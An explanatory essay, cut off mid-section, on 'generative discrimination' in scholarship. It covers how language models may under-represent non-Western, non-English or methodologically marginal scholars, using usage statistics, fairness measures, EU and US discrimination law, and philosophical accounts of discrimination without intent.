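# Generative discrimination: how generative AI reproduces inequality in scholarship without intent

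## Inequality in scholarship and the arrival of language models

Generative discrimination is a disadvantage to a group that results from a generative AI model's output, whether or not anyone intended it. Lawyers coined the term for biased outputs about groups that the law protects. Other writers have since applied it to scholarship, where it concerns whose work researchers find, cite, accept and listen to. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, summarise and judge text. Many researchers first used one in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Scholarship was already unequal by then, and much of the later argument is about how much the models add to that inequality and how much they only pass it on.

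### Recognition before the models

Over 80% of indexed scientific journals publish in English, according to the review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*. Researchers who grew up speaking another language are at a disadvantage when they prepare a manuscript, answer reviewers or seek promotion.

Research output is also uneven across countries. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, sorted about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 by the first author's country. China and the United States together produced well over a third of them. No African country was in the top twenty, and India had fewer papers in the sample (14,173) than Switzerland (15,389). These figures measure output, not recognition, and they probably overstate the gap somewhat because the sample includes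 only English-language articles with a standard four-part structure. Still, language models learn what biomedical research looks like from this kind of text.

The classic account of unequal recognition is *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the sociologist Robert Merton. He used the term "Matthew effect" to mean that well-known scientists gain more recognition for a given contribution, while scientists without a reputation gain less for a comparable one. The name comes from the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which whoever has much receives more and whoever has little loses even that. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who described the effect in papers written jointly by a famous and an unknown author, and in cases where two people of different rank independently made the same discovery. He trusted their testimony because they were the ones who benefited.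 He also cited a study by Crane, who found that highly productive scientists at a major university won recognition more often than equally productive ones at a lesser university.

Interviews cannot determine whether the famous author simply did better work. An anecdote Merton used comes closer, because the text stays the same. The MIT Press Reader's *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect* recounts how the physicist Lord Rayleigh's name was accidentally left off a manuscript for the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then accepted it after learning who had written it.

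According to Merton, the process also runs "without deliberate intent on the part of any group". Recognition brings better facilities, these make further good work easier, and that work earns more recognition. He thought the effect was partly useful. He quoted a figure that any one chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, so a known name helped readers decide what to open. Relying on known names penalised newcomers but made some new findings more visible. The Matthew effect is therefore harder to condemn outright than plain prejudice, and anyone who builds a tool to pick ten papers out of ten thousand faces the same difficulty.

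Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, pointed to the many past and contemporary cases of women scientists whom colleagues had ignored, denied credit or dropped from sight. She proposed calling this the "Matilda effect", after the American suffragist Matilda J. Gage. Her cases establish a pattern but do not measure how often it occurs.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

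Definitions of a large language model vary. *Transforming scholarly landscapes*, a study of how the models spread beyond computer science, defines them as systems that use the transformer design, have more than 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and have learned from massive collections of text. A transformer is a network that predicts the next word in a passage by weighing the earlier words against one another.

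A language model learns from a body of text called its training corpus. During training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). The training process then adjusts the model's parameters to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeated over trillions of words, this produces a program that continues text fluently, and it also determines much of what the program writes by default. A surname that often appears near a topic becomes a likely continuation when that topic comes up. A scholar whose books are missing from the corpus does not gain this advantage, even though nobody wrote a rule against her. Tali Otmani (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur*, describes the corpora as mostly English-language and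 centred on the West, based on earlier literature rather than her own measurements.

After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model on examples of good answers. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Post-training shapes tone, caution and format. It can also change which answer the model gives first, so a skew in the output may not come from the corpus alone.

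When the finished model writes, it computes a score for each candidate next word, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. This drawing is sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. A common rule gives candidate $i$, with score $z_i$, the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, sets how adventurous the draw is. Suppose a student asks for one leading scholar on some topic, and three surnames have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ they come up in about 67%, 24% and 9% of answers. At $T = 0.5$ the shares are roughly 87%, 12% and 2%. The scores have not moved, yet the third scholar has gone from one answer in eleven to one in sixty-three. No single answer looks wrong, and only someone who asked the question many times would notice her absence.

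Many current systems also search the web or an index of papers and supply the model with passages from which it composes its answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, a review of the field, presents OpenScholar, a scientific assistant that ties its syntheses to identified passages and citations, as a more defensible use than free text generation. Retrieval reduces fabrication, but papers are still selected twice, first by the search ranking and again when the model mentions some of the retrieved papers and omits others.

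### Where models enter scholarly work

Language models are now used in nearly every stage of research. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) divide research into funding, research tasks, publication with peer review, and the later use of results. They find AI in all four stages, starting with the writing of grant proposals.

Literature search comes early in research. *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现* (冯, 2026), an article for a Chinese science newspaper, describes a Springer Nature white paper based on more than 10,400 responses worldwide. Nearly half of the respondents regularly used AI to gather information and to edit. General-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools respondents named, so researchers probably do much of this searching with ordinary chatbots rather than tools made for finding papers.

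Authors also use language models for drafting and translation. In samples of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that by December 2025 authors had used a model on 68% of passages from discussion sections but only 32% of passages from methods sections. Use for translation is harder to measure. Holzwarth and colleagues list surveys from spring 2024 in which 8% of 5,229 researchers had used a model to translate a paper, while 40% of 1,043 had used one for help with translation. The wording of the question probably explains some of the gap.

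Some social scientists have begun to replace human participants with models, asking a model to answer a questionnaire as a person of a given description would. Tali Otmani cites Park and colleagues' simulated respondents, which reproduced human answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, at a rate of 85%. She objects that such a result assumes that the people simulated come from well-documented populations. Castellacci and colleagues also call the fidelity of these substitutes contested.

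Peer review has the strictest rules, and many journals restrict or forbid the use of models. Even so, more than a quarter of the scientists in an OpenAI study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, according to 许 (2026) in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. The figure may overstate how many used it for peer review, since researchers also use models to assess their own drafts before submission. OpenAI's team sorted the messages with software and did not read them, which protected privacy but meant that no person could check the categories.

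### How common the use is

Surveys and usage logs agree that it is common and disagree on nearly everything else.

- Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, the OpenAI study just mentioned, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use. Everyone in the sample had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so it tells how users use the tool and not how many researchers do.
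- Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a study led from Google, found that nearly half of more than 600 surveyed scientists used some form of AI every day.
- In Russia, 85% of about 1,200 scientists used AI, by a Higher School of Economics survey that appears in Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026).

Another approach estimates model use from researchers' prose rather than from what they report. Models overuse certain words, most famously "delves". In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analysed 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, comparing each word's frequency in 2024 with a projection from 2021 and 2022. The excess implied that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with a model. The lower bound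 was 41% for computational papers from China and 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined.

That 13.5% was a floor, and a low one. The word "these" shows why. On past trends it should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, and it appeared in 50%. The gap of 17 points is the older kind of estimate. But a third of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and a model's hand in those leaves no trace in the gap. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore divided by the share that would not have contained it. With $q$ for the observed frequency, $p$ for the projected one and $\beta$ for the share of assisted texts,

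$$\beta \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p} = \frac{0.17}{0.67} \approx 0.25.$$

Large sets of such words raise the bound, bringing it close to the true value in the team's simulations. For full papers, the estimate reached 89% by the end of 2025.

| Source | Texts | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts, at least | 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts | 31% |
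| Holzwarth and colleagues | The same, 2025 | Abstracts | 53% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers, December 2025 | Papers with a trace anywhere | 89% |

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, estimated the share of *sentences* that a model had substantially altered, beyond correcting grammar, in 1.1 million papers up to September 2024. In abstracts, the share was 22.5% for computer science, 18.0% for electrical engineering, 8.9% for journals of the Nature portfolio and 7.7% for mathematics. These figures cannot be meaningfully compared with percentages of papers. The method also requires samples of model-written text for comparison, as does *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), which used abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. The choice of samples strongly affects the estimate. Holzwarth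 and colleagues note that two teams using this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 arrived at 18% and 35%.

The word-trend method avoids that problem, but nobody can observe how often scientists would write "crucial" today if ChatGPT had never existed. Saad and Ting (2026) focused on this uncertainty in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, an analysis of 207,111 papers. They extended the pre-2020 trend under three assumptions and estimated the assisted share for 2025 at 54%, or up to 26 points higher depending on the assumption. No variation they tried brought it below 36%. The exact share is uncertain, but the 2024 figures are plainly out of date.

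Use is also uneven, and is roughly highest among researchers who were previously at a disadvantage. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated use at 37% in countries where most people speak English natively and 72% elsewhere, with South Korea at 85% and the United Kingdom at 28%. Part of this gap could be an illusion, because native speakers may be better at removing the telltale words, as Kobak and colleagues warned. Their own estimates for men and women hardly differed (11% and 10%). In the Springer Nature survey that 冯 reported, about 48% of early-career researchers regularly used AI to gather information or edit papers, against 34% of senior ones. Only 11% of respondents had institutional funding for their main AI tool. The rest mostly used free versions or paid for the tool themselves, which suggests that the quality of the help already depends on what a researcher can afford.

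Authors rarely declare this use. Saad and Ting found a declaration in 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025, about one for every 66 papers with a trace of AI use. Nearly half of journal authors in an Oxford University Press survey did not acknowledge the extent of their use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). Not disclosing is a reasonable strategy for an individual author, since disclosure may count against the manuscript. Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence that revealing AI assistance lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Authors who rely on a model for their English have the most to disclose.

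## What "generative discrimination" means

Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Mittelstadt and Wachter introduced the term in *Generative Discrimination* (2024), which examines what European non-discrimination law can do about biased output from generative AI. They wrote it as a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*, published in December 2025. They sort discriminatory output into two categories, according to how much of it someone has to see to recognise the discrimination.

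Demeaning and abusive content can appear in a single output, so people can object to it without statistics. It includes insults, hate speech, stereotypes and misclassification, where a system puts a person into a wrong or degrading category. In one example, the German language model Luminous completed the words "Muslims are" with "the enemies of humanity".

Inadequate representation is visible only across many outputs. Hacker and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* test of Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image program. When asked for a person receiving social services, the program produced only pictures of non-white people, most of them dark-skinned, although 63% of food stamp recipients in the United States were white. Any one of those pictures could pass as a fair depiction of someone on benefits.

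The categories overlap a little. In a UNESCO study that the chapter also cites, Meta's model Llama 2 completed "a gay person is" negatively in 70% of cases, while GPT-3.5 gave positive or neutral completions in 80%. Each hostile sentence is objectionable alone, but comparing the two models requires counting their responses. Non-inclusive language, such as a German masculine noun used for customers of both sexes, falls under inadequate representation even though a single sentence can show it. The categories are best read as a guide to the evidence a complaint usually needs.

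In scholarship, nearly all of the problem is inadequate representation. If a chatbot insulted Nigerian historians, there would be a scandal and probably a quick fix, but neither happens when it hardly ever mentions them.

The harm done by a missing name is less obvious. Hacker and colleagues borrow from legal theories of "substantive equality", which count stigma, humiliation and misrecognition as harms even when nobody has lost a job or a loan. People can suffer these harms directly, by reading demeaning output about themselves, or indirectly, when skewed output changes what other users believe about their group. Hacker and colleagues perhaps come closest to discussing scholarship when they add that, on a large enough scale, the result can be a whitewashed history, or silence about the history of marginalised groups.

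### Generating and scoring

Before chatbots, lawyers had written a good deal about discrimination by AI, mostly about systems that score, rank or classify people. For example, a bank might refuse someone a loan because of the credit score its system gave her. An auditor can compare refusal rates between groups, and the applicant can point to the loan she did not get.

A generative system produces text and images, so the disadvantage may lie in tone, content or context. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a model that consistently describes men slightly more favourably than women. There may be no refused applicant and no decision to appeal. Random sampling makes auditing even harder. They distinguish generative models from search engines. An image search for "CEO" also returns mostly white men, but it retrieves existing pictures, whereas a generative model makes new ones. They call generative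 discrimination only "partially novel", which seems right. The contrast with search is weakest for research tools that retrieve papers before writing about them.

The distinction between generating and scoring applies to tasks, and one product can do both. A language model is scoring when it sorts job applications or gives a manuscript six out of ten, and the older analysis fits these uses well. The same model is generating when it names the leading scholars in a field. An investigator can test the manuscript score by changing the author's name and seeing whether the score changes, but to test the list she has to count how many scholars from each group are on it.

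### Two hundred answers

Suppose 30% of the scholars in a field work outside the West. An investigator opens 200 separate conversations with a model and asks each time for one leading scholar. The model names someone from outside the West 10 times.

How many times should it have done so? Hacker and colleagues list four possible measures of equal representation and acknowledge that they partly conflict.

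| Measure | What it asks for | Expected number out of 200 | Shortfall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute statistical parity | The same number from each group | 100 | 90 |
| Relative statistical parity | Each group's share of the field | 60 | 50 |
| Normative distribution | A share that someone has chosen, here 40% | 80 | 70 |
| Random selection | Each answer drawn by lot from the field | 60 on average | 50 on average |

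Random selection differs from relative parity because it allows for luck. If each answer is an independent draw with a 30% chance of landing outside the West, the standard deviation of the count is

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 6.5.$$

About 95% of such runs would give between 47 and 73 names. A count of 10 is nearly eight standard deviations below the average and would occur by chance less than once in a billion billion runs.

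This model is easy to judge because it fails on every measure. Hacker and colleagues similarly simplify their legal analysis by assuming a system that meets none of the four. A model that named 52 non-Western scholars would be harder to judge. It would miss exact proportionality by 8, well within what random selection allows, but fall far short of the chosen target and the equal split. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure first, and a bad choice can let a discriminatory system pass. Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, used four case studies to show how this can happen when technical tests don't match legal standards, so that developers report a system as fair even though it discriminates in use.

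Even with the measure fixed, the choice of reference population can eliminate the finding. The figure of 60 assumes a comparison with everyone in the field, but the question was about *leading* scholars. If people outside the West make up 12% of the field's most cited authors, the expected count is 24 with a standard deviation of 4.6, and 10 is still about three standard deviations low. If they make up 5%, the expected count is exactly 10, and the model would have reproduced the field's existing pattern of recognition, including the Matthew effect.

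Hacker and colleagues use pictures of heart surgeons to ask whether accuracy excuses generative discrimination. If 60% of a country's heart surgeons are white men, a model could draw white men 60% of the time, or it could follow some preferred standard. They favour the preferred standard, but they call the question open and expect good answers to differ between, say, India and Mozambique.

Their preference is easier to accept for pictures than for scholarship, because a picture of an invented surgeon isn't a claim about any real one, while a list of leading scholars is supposed to be true. Overriding facts can cause problems, as it did when Google's Gemini drew Black Founding Fathers and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. If a user asks who is the most cited, altering the answer for balance would misinform them. But there is no factual answer to whom they should read. Citations are one imperfect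 guide, and relying on them alone is a choice that somebody could reasonably dispute.

In this example, a single user would also have trouble noticing the skew. A student who asks once gets a Western name with 95% probability from this model and 70% probability from a proportionate one. A student who asks ten times would get only Western names about 60% of the time from the skewed model and 3% of the time from the proportionate one, and so might begin to suspect a skew. But the 200 questions could equally come from 200 students who each ask once, and none of them would see the pattern in the combined answers.

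*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that generative AI makes choices about representation *more* visible because many kinds of users can test and contest the outputs. This argument has some merit, since a short script can ask a model the same question 200 times, which nobody could do with a professor. The same work also cautions that some skews reflect legitimate cultural specificity. A question about sociology asked in French may properly bring up more French sociologists. But the choices become visible only when someone counts the outputs and compares the count with a defensible figure.

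### From protected groups to bodies of knowledge

Tali Otmani applies the term to higher education, using it for the mechanisms by which generative AI perpetuates inequalities in the construction of knowledge. In her account, the distinctive feature of generative discrimination is that it arises from how the algorithms work, without anyone intending to exclude people.

She credits this definition to Hacker and his co-authors. But their chapter is about non-discrimination law and the groups it protects, not the construction of knowledge, so the definition is better treated as her own extension of their term.

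Hacker and colleagues count output as discriminatory whether or not anyone meant it to be, whereas Tali Otmani treats the absence of intent as part of what defines the phenomenon. If a developer secretly instructed a model to leave out chemists of Iranian origin, the first version would cover the result, but Otmani's, read strictly, would not. The first version is more practical because outsiders can usually see what a model produces but can rarely find out why.

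The bigger change is in who is disadvantaged. The European directives that Hacker and colleagues discuss protect people on grounds of gender, age, ethnicity, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. Tali Otmani is concerned with researchers who study populations that the corpora barely cover, use qualitative methods, write in a non-dominant language or challenge an established framework. None of these is a protected ground in itself. A language requirement can be indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnicity, as when an employer demands flawless German for a job that does not need it. Ethnography has no comparably direct link to a protected group.

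Several assumptions behind the legal concept need to be justified when the disadvantaged party is a language, a method or a body of research.

One question is who the victim is. A method has no dignity to violate, so if a model neglects participatory research, in which the people studied help design the study, the victims must be the researchers who work that way, the people they work with, or readers who miss the findings. The seriousness of the complaint depends on which of these groups is harmed. One way to identify a victim is through the philosophical concept of epistemic injustice, which refers to wrongs done to people as knowers.

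Relevance is harder still to judge, because a study's method can be a good reason to leave it out of a reading list, whereas a chemist's ethnicity never is. A model is right to rank randomised trials above case studies when asked whether a drug lowers blood pressure. But if it is asked how patients live with the drug and again offers only trials, it has left out the relevant research. Counting methods is not enough to distinguish these cases. Somebody has to judge what the question called for, and people trained in different methods will judge differently.

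The four measures are also harder to apply to methods and languages. An equal split among the world's thousands of languages is impossible in 200 answers. Hacker and colleagues concede that even protected groups cannot all be represented equally in every context. Relative parity requires a total from which to calculate shares, and the obvious source is an index of journals. Since over 80% of indexed journals publish in English, a model that cited 160 English-language papers out of 200 would look roughly proportionate, however much unindexed work exists in Portuguese or Indonesian. Random selection from the index has the same weakness. The remaining measure is a chosen target, but it is unclear who would have the authority to choose one for methods and languages.

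Finally, a sociologist can escape the disadvantage by switching to English or learning statistics, whereas she cannot change her ethnic origin. This probably makes the disadvantage less unjust to her than ethnic discrimination would be, but it does not help the work in the language or method she abandons.

This makes the extended concept weaker as an accusation, but it doesn't make Tali Otmani's extension a mistake, because a body of research can lose attention for bad reasons. A skew against women in a list of scholars immediately calls for an explanation, whereas a skew against case studies might be discrimination or sound judgement about evidence, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

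### Neighbouring problems

People use "bias" for several things that overlap with generative discrimination. In statistics, it means the gap between what a procedure gives on average and the true value. If the true share is 30% and the model's long-run share is 5%, the bias is

$$0.05 - 0.30 = -0.25.$$

Statistical bias does not necessarily hurt anyone. For example, a model that consistently overstates melting points is statistically biased. A model with no statistical bias can also fail a test of representation. If it named exactly 60 non-Western scholars, it would match the field but fall 20 short of the 40% target.

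*Bias in Computer Systems*, by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum (1996), uses a narrower definition, which counts a system as biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. This excludes a credit system that turns down people who have repeatedly failed to pay, because its decisions are not unfair. It also excludes a random glitch that spoils one applicant's record, which is unfair to her but not systematic. Inadequate representation fits this definition well, because researchers can show by counting that it is systematic, though they still have to argue that it is unfair.

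They also sorted bias by where it comes from. The count of 10 out of 200 could have any of their three origins.

- **Pre-existing bias** comes from society, or from the people who build a system, and is there before the system exists. The training corpus might simply praise Western scholars far more often than others.
- **Technical bias** comes from the constraints and workings of the technology. Friedman and Nissenbaum's examples include airline booking systems, where a small screen showed a few flights at a time and whichever airline the ranking put first gained business. A chatbot that gives a single name has, in effect, a one-line screen. A low sampling temperature can add to the problem. If a model's scores give two surnames, one Western and one not, 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, a temperature of about 0.29 cuts the second to 5%, or 10 answers out of 200, although the scores are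 exactly proportionate.
- **Emergent bias** appears only in use, often because the users or the state of knowledge are no longer what the designers had in mind. A company might build a study assistant for American courses whose reading lists really are 95% Western. A university in Nairobi then adopts it for courses where that is badly wrong, and nothing inside the assistant has changed.

Tali Otmani draws a similar distinction from recent literature between a system's design, its training data and its uses. This fits awkwardly with her statement that generative discrimination lies in how the algorithms work. Read literally, that statement describes technical bias, while most of her evidence, about English-language and Western-centred corpora, concerns preexisting bias. The difference matters for repairing a system, because a higher temperature would fix the two-surname model but do little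 for one whose corpus barely mentions the missing scholars.

Fabricating references is a separate problem from generative discrimination. A model that invents a plausible article has made a factual error, and if it does so equally often on every subject, it misleads everyone alike. Tali Otmani therefore discusses invented references separately, as a problem of how far anyone can trust generated text. The two problems overlap when a model makes these errors more often on some subjects than on others. If a model invented one reference in fifty on French history and one in eight on Senegalese history, historians of Senegal could object to the unequal treatment as well as to the errors.

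Deliberate misuse is harder to separate. Hacker and colleagues' examples of demeaning content include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users tricked into abusive remarks within a day of its launch in 2016. They judge the output, so Tay's remarks count even though the users were malicious. For scholarship, it makes sense to use a stricter definition that excludes deliberate misuse. A reviewer who tells a model to find reasons for rejecting a rival's paper is committing ordinary misconduct with a new tool. The term is needed for cases without misuse, such as when a reviewer asks only for a rigorous report and the model is more rigorous with authors from obscure universities.

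## Whether discrimination needs intent

Accusing someone of discrimination usually implies that they meant to discriminate. Presumably nobody at an AI company intended to exclude historians of Senegal from a reading list, and the student who asked for the list certainly didn't. The case for calling the skewed list discrimination anyway rests on five claims.

1. A practice can wrong a group even though nobody aims at that result.
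2. A model's outputs, taken together, are such a practice.
3. They leave some scholars or groups worse off.
4. Nothing adequately justifies leaving them worse off.
5. Somebody can answer for it.

The charge of discrimination without intent depends on three claims: that a practice can discriminate without anyone intending it, that this practice disadvantages a group, and that the disadvantage is not justified. A critic needs to refute only one of them. Courts accepted the first long ago, but the other two are much harder to establish in scholarship.

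### Unintended discrimination in law

EU law bans direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. In the 2008 *Feryn* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company director's public statement that he would not hire "immigrants" could be direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary to achieve it. For example, a law firm could probably justify demanding flawless German, because its lawyers draft official documents.

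Hacker and colleagues explain that intent is irrelevant to both direct and indirect discrimination, though many people assume that "direct" means deliberate. An employer whose AI system marks down applicants with an immigrant background is responsible even if the employer can prove the discrimination was accidental.

American law bases its distinction more on intent. "Disparate treatment" covers intentional discrimination and the open use of a protected characteristic, while "disparate impact" covers neutral practices with unequal results. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the state, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court did not find any intent to discriminate, but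 it ruled against the company because the company had not shown that the requirements were related to the work. Zollo and colleagues explain that, under the doctrine that grew out of the case, an employer can defend a practice on business grounds but must drop it if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same objective.

Laws against unintended disadvantage don't prove that it is morally wrong. Legislators might ban it only because motives are hard to prove, or because they want to narrow the gaps between groups. The legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan takes roughly this second aim to be the purpose of such law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* therefore treats the moral question separately.

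### Motive, harm and structure

The encyclopedia's basic definition of discrimination is disadvantaging someone because of a trait she has. Much of the dispute about intent is over what "because of" means. It might refer to a motive, so that the trait must be among someone's reasons for acting, or to a cause, so that the trait only has to explain the disadvantage, whatever anyone was thinking.

A model might give the same manuscript 7 out of 10 under a Dutch name and 6 under a Nigerian one. Looking for a motive would not explain the difference, but the name plainly caused it. Researchers look for such effects with a swapped-identity audit, in which they change only the author's name, institution or rank and keep the text the same. This is close to what philosophers and lawyers call a "but for" test, which here means asking whether the author would have received the point but for her name.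 The philosopher Lily Hu has pointed out that the tester must decide which related facts to hold constant, and that this decision can presuppose the answer. For example, an auditor who swaps the name but leaves an address in Lagos has already decided which aspects of being a Nigerian author count.

Benjamin Eidelson's theory looks like the hardest to reconcile with unintended discrimination. He thinks the wrong is disrespect, which means failing to give someone's interests the weight an equal's interests deserve when deciding what to do. A language model doesn't obviously deliberate in this way, so its output alone may not be disrespectful. But Eidelson thinks disrespect is possible without hostility, because respect includes making some effort to find out what people's interests are. A company that sells a research tool worldwide without checking how it treats African authors has arguably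 not made that effort. His theory gives much weaker grounds for criticizing a company that checked carefully and still missed the problem.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and he gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. He allows that harm can build up over many small acts, so his account fits the slow effects that worry critics of AI in research. A standard objection is that each act then contributes so little that nobody seems responsible for the total. This objection is weaker for a model, because a model that leaves a scholar out of a million answers could affect her far more than one reader who overlooks her. On this view, though, the accusation requires evidence that the overlooked scholars lose readers, posts or standing.

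Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which depends on how they have been treated in the past and how much power the discriminator has. Her account fits a model that describes a region's universities as second-rate, but it does not fit well when a model leaves one scholar off a list of ten, because that omission has no settled social meaning.

Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in several independent ways. It can keep a group in a subordinate position, deny people something they need to take a full part in society, or force them to treat a trait as a burden in every decision they make. An example of the last is a researcher who wonders before each submission whether to leave out the name of her university. Moreau also describes "structural accommodations", which are neutral-looking arrangements that suit a dominant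 group and make everyone else look abnormal. The use of English as the default language of science is plausibly one. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Moreau on Discrimination*, praised her treatment of both direct and indirect discrimination. Other critics suspect that her theory depends mostly on subordination. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the scholars a model neglects are subordinate or just little known.

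Iris Marion Young's account of injustice relies least on motive. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagined Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness although her landlord, her employer and the officials she meets all behave acceptably. Young called this structural injustice, in which many people act within accepted rules but together leave others exposed to deprivation. Literature search with a language model could work in the same way if publishers, developers and students each act reasonably and the same scholars still go unread. But in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young had preferred to keep the word "discrimination" for explicit policies of exclusion, partly because the word directs attention to culprits and away from the situation of the people who lose out. She could therefore have agreed that the unread scholars suffer an injustice without calling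 it discrimination.

On nearly all of these accounts, a practice can wrong a group even if no one intends it to. The accounts differ over what else must be true, and most require something that a count of names can't establish.

### When nobody has made a decision

A defender of the models could accept all of that but object that a chatbot turns nobody down, whereas the workers in *Griggs* were denied better jobs. Zollo and colleagues see this as an obstacle to applying American discrimination law to generative output, which often involves no decision to deny someone something.

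Hacker and colleagues respond with an analogy to a nightclub. Putting bouncers on the door is a neutral policy, even if some of them occasionally turn people away because of their ethnicity, and a court could examine the policy's overall effect. In the same way, a court could treat the use of a generative system as one practice and examine all of its output together. This is a good answer to the worry that separate outputs don't add up to a practice, but it does less to show that anyone is worse off. Unlike someone turned away by a bouncer, an overlooked scholar has no moment at which they know they have lost something.

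Philosophers distinguish a local disadvantage, which sets someone back in one respect, from a global one, which leaves them worse off overall. A woman who loses her job because of her sex and then finds a better one has still suffered a local disadvantage. A scholar whose career goes well could likewise suffer one by losing readers through one channel.

The model's effect on her readership depends on how many people would have found her article without it. Suppose 1,000 students a year ask a model for reading on her topic, and it names her article to 40 of them. If 200 would otherwise have found the article through a librarian or a database, she has lost 160 readers, though no one rejected her. If only 20 would have found it, the model has doubled her readership. An audit that counts mentions would record 40 in both cases, so it can't show whether she lost or gained readers.

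Courts require more than a loss of readers to find discrimination. Hacker and colleagues conclude from *Feryn* and a later case about a statement on gay job applicants that a statement about hiring is direct discrimination when it relates to an actual recruitment policy, has a decisive influence on hiring, and is public. A general chatbot's remark about who matters in sociology would normally not meet the first two conditions. Indirect discrimination requires a "particular disadvantage" in a field that the law covers, such as employment or services open to the public, and 160 missing readers would hardly count. If a university asked a model to rank the applicants for a lectureship, the output would feed into hiring and ordinary employment law would apply. But a scholar who blamed a failed promotion on years of missing mentions would have to prove that the missing mentions led to fewer readers,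 that fewer readers led to fewer citations, and that fewer citations changed the committee's vote.

Harassment law doesn't require a tangible loss, but it does require conduct that violates someone's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment. Omitting a person's work rarely does that. Hacker and colleagues accept that unbalanced content will usually fall outside the existing legal categories, and they recommend widening them. They draw on *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court held that segregated schools were unequal even where the buildings, curricula and salaries matched, because separation marked Black children as inferior. They stress that they aren't equating the two harms, only showing that courts can recognise an intangible one. The analogy fits insults and stereotypes better than omissions, because an overlooked scholar may never find out,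 whereas the children in *Brown* knew that the state had separated them.

One could also object that EU equality law doesn't protect scholars of a region or a method as such. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does prohibit discrimination based on language, but it applies only in matters of EU law, and lawyers dispute whether it binds private companies, which build most of the models.

Whether a disadvantage counts as discrimination in the moral sense depends on which traits can be grounds for it. The concept has to be narrower here than it is for philosophers who accept any trait, even birth in a pink hospital. Otherwise having few citations would be a ground, and every ranking by citations would be discriminatory by definition. Lippert-Rasmussen limits the concept to traits that shape how people treat one another across many areas of life. Ethnicity and nationality qualify, and native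 language often does. A preference for interviews over regressions doesn't, since it may matter to a journal editor but not to a landlord or a border guard. Others limit the concept to groups with a history of disadvantage, which would cover many scholars in formerly colonised countries but not an unfashionable school of Swiss economists. On either view, "discrimination" is a reasonable word for disadvantage by region or language. It is reasonable for disadvantage by method only where the method is closely tied to such a group, as some Indigenous research methods are.

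### The model as a mirror

Hacker and colleagues argue that a company cannot excuse skewed output by saying that balanced training data were hard to find and that the output merely reflects how power and wealth are distributed in the world. Non-discrimination law, in their view, exists to stop people from using custom or the status quo to justify repeating old biases, so a developer must at least make reasonable efforts to diversify the output. Their example concerns pictures and text in general, but people often defend a skewed model with the similar claim that it only mirrors the literature.

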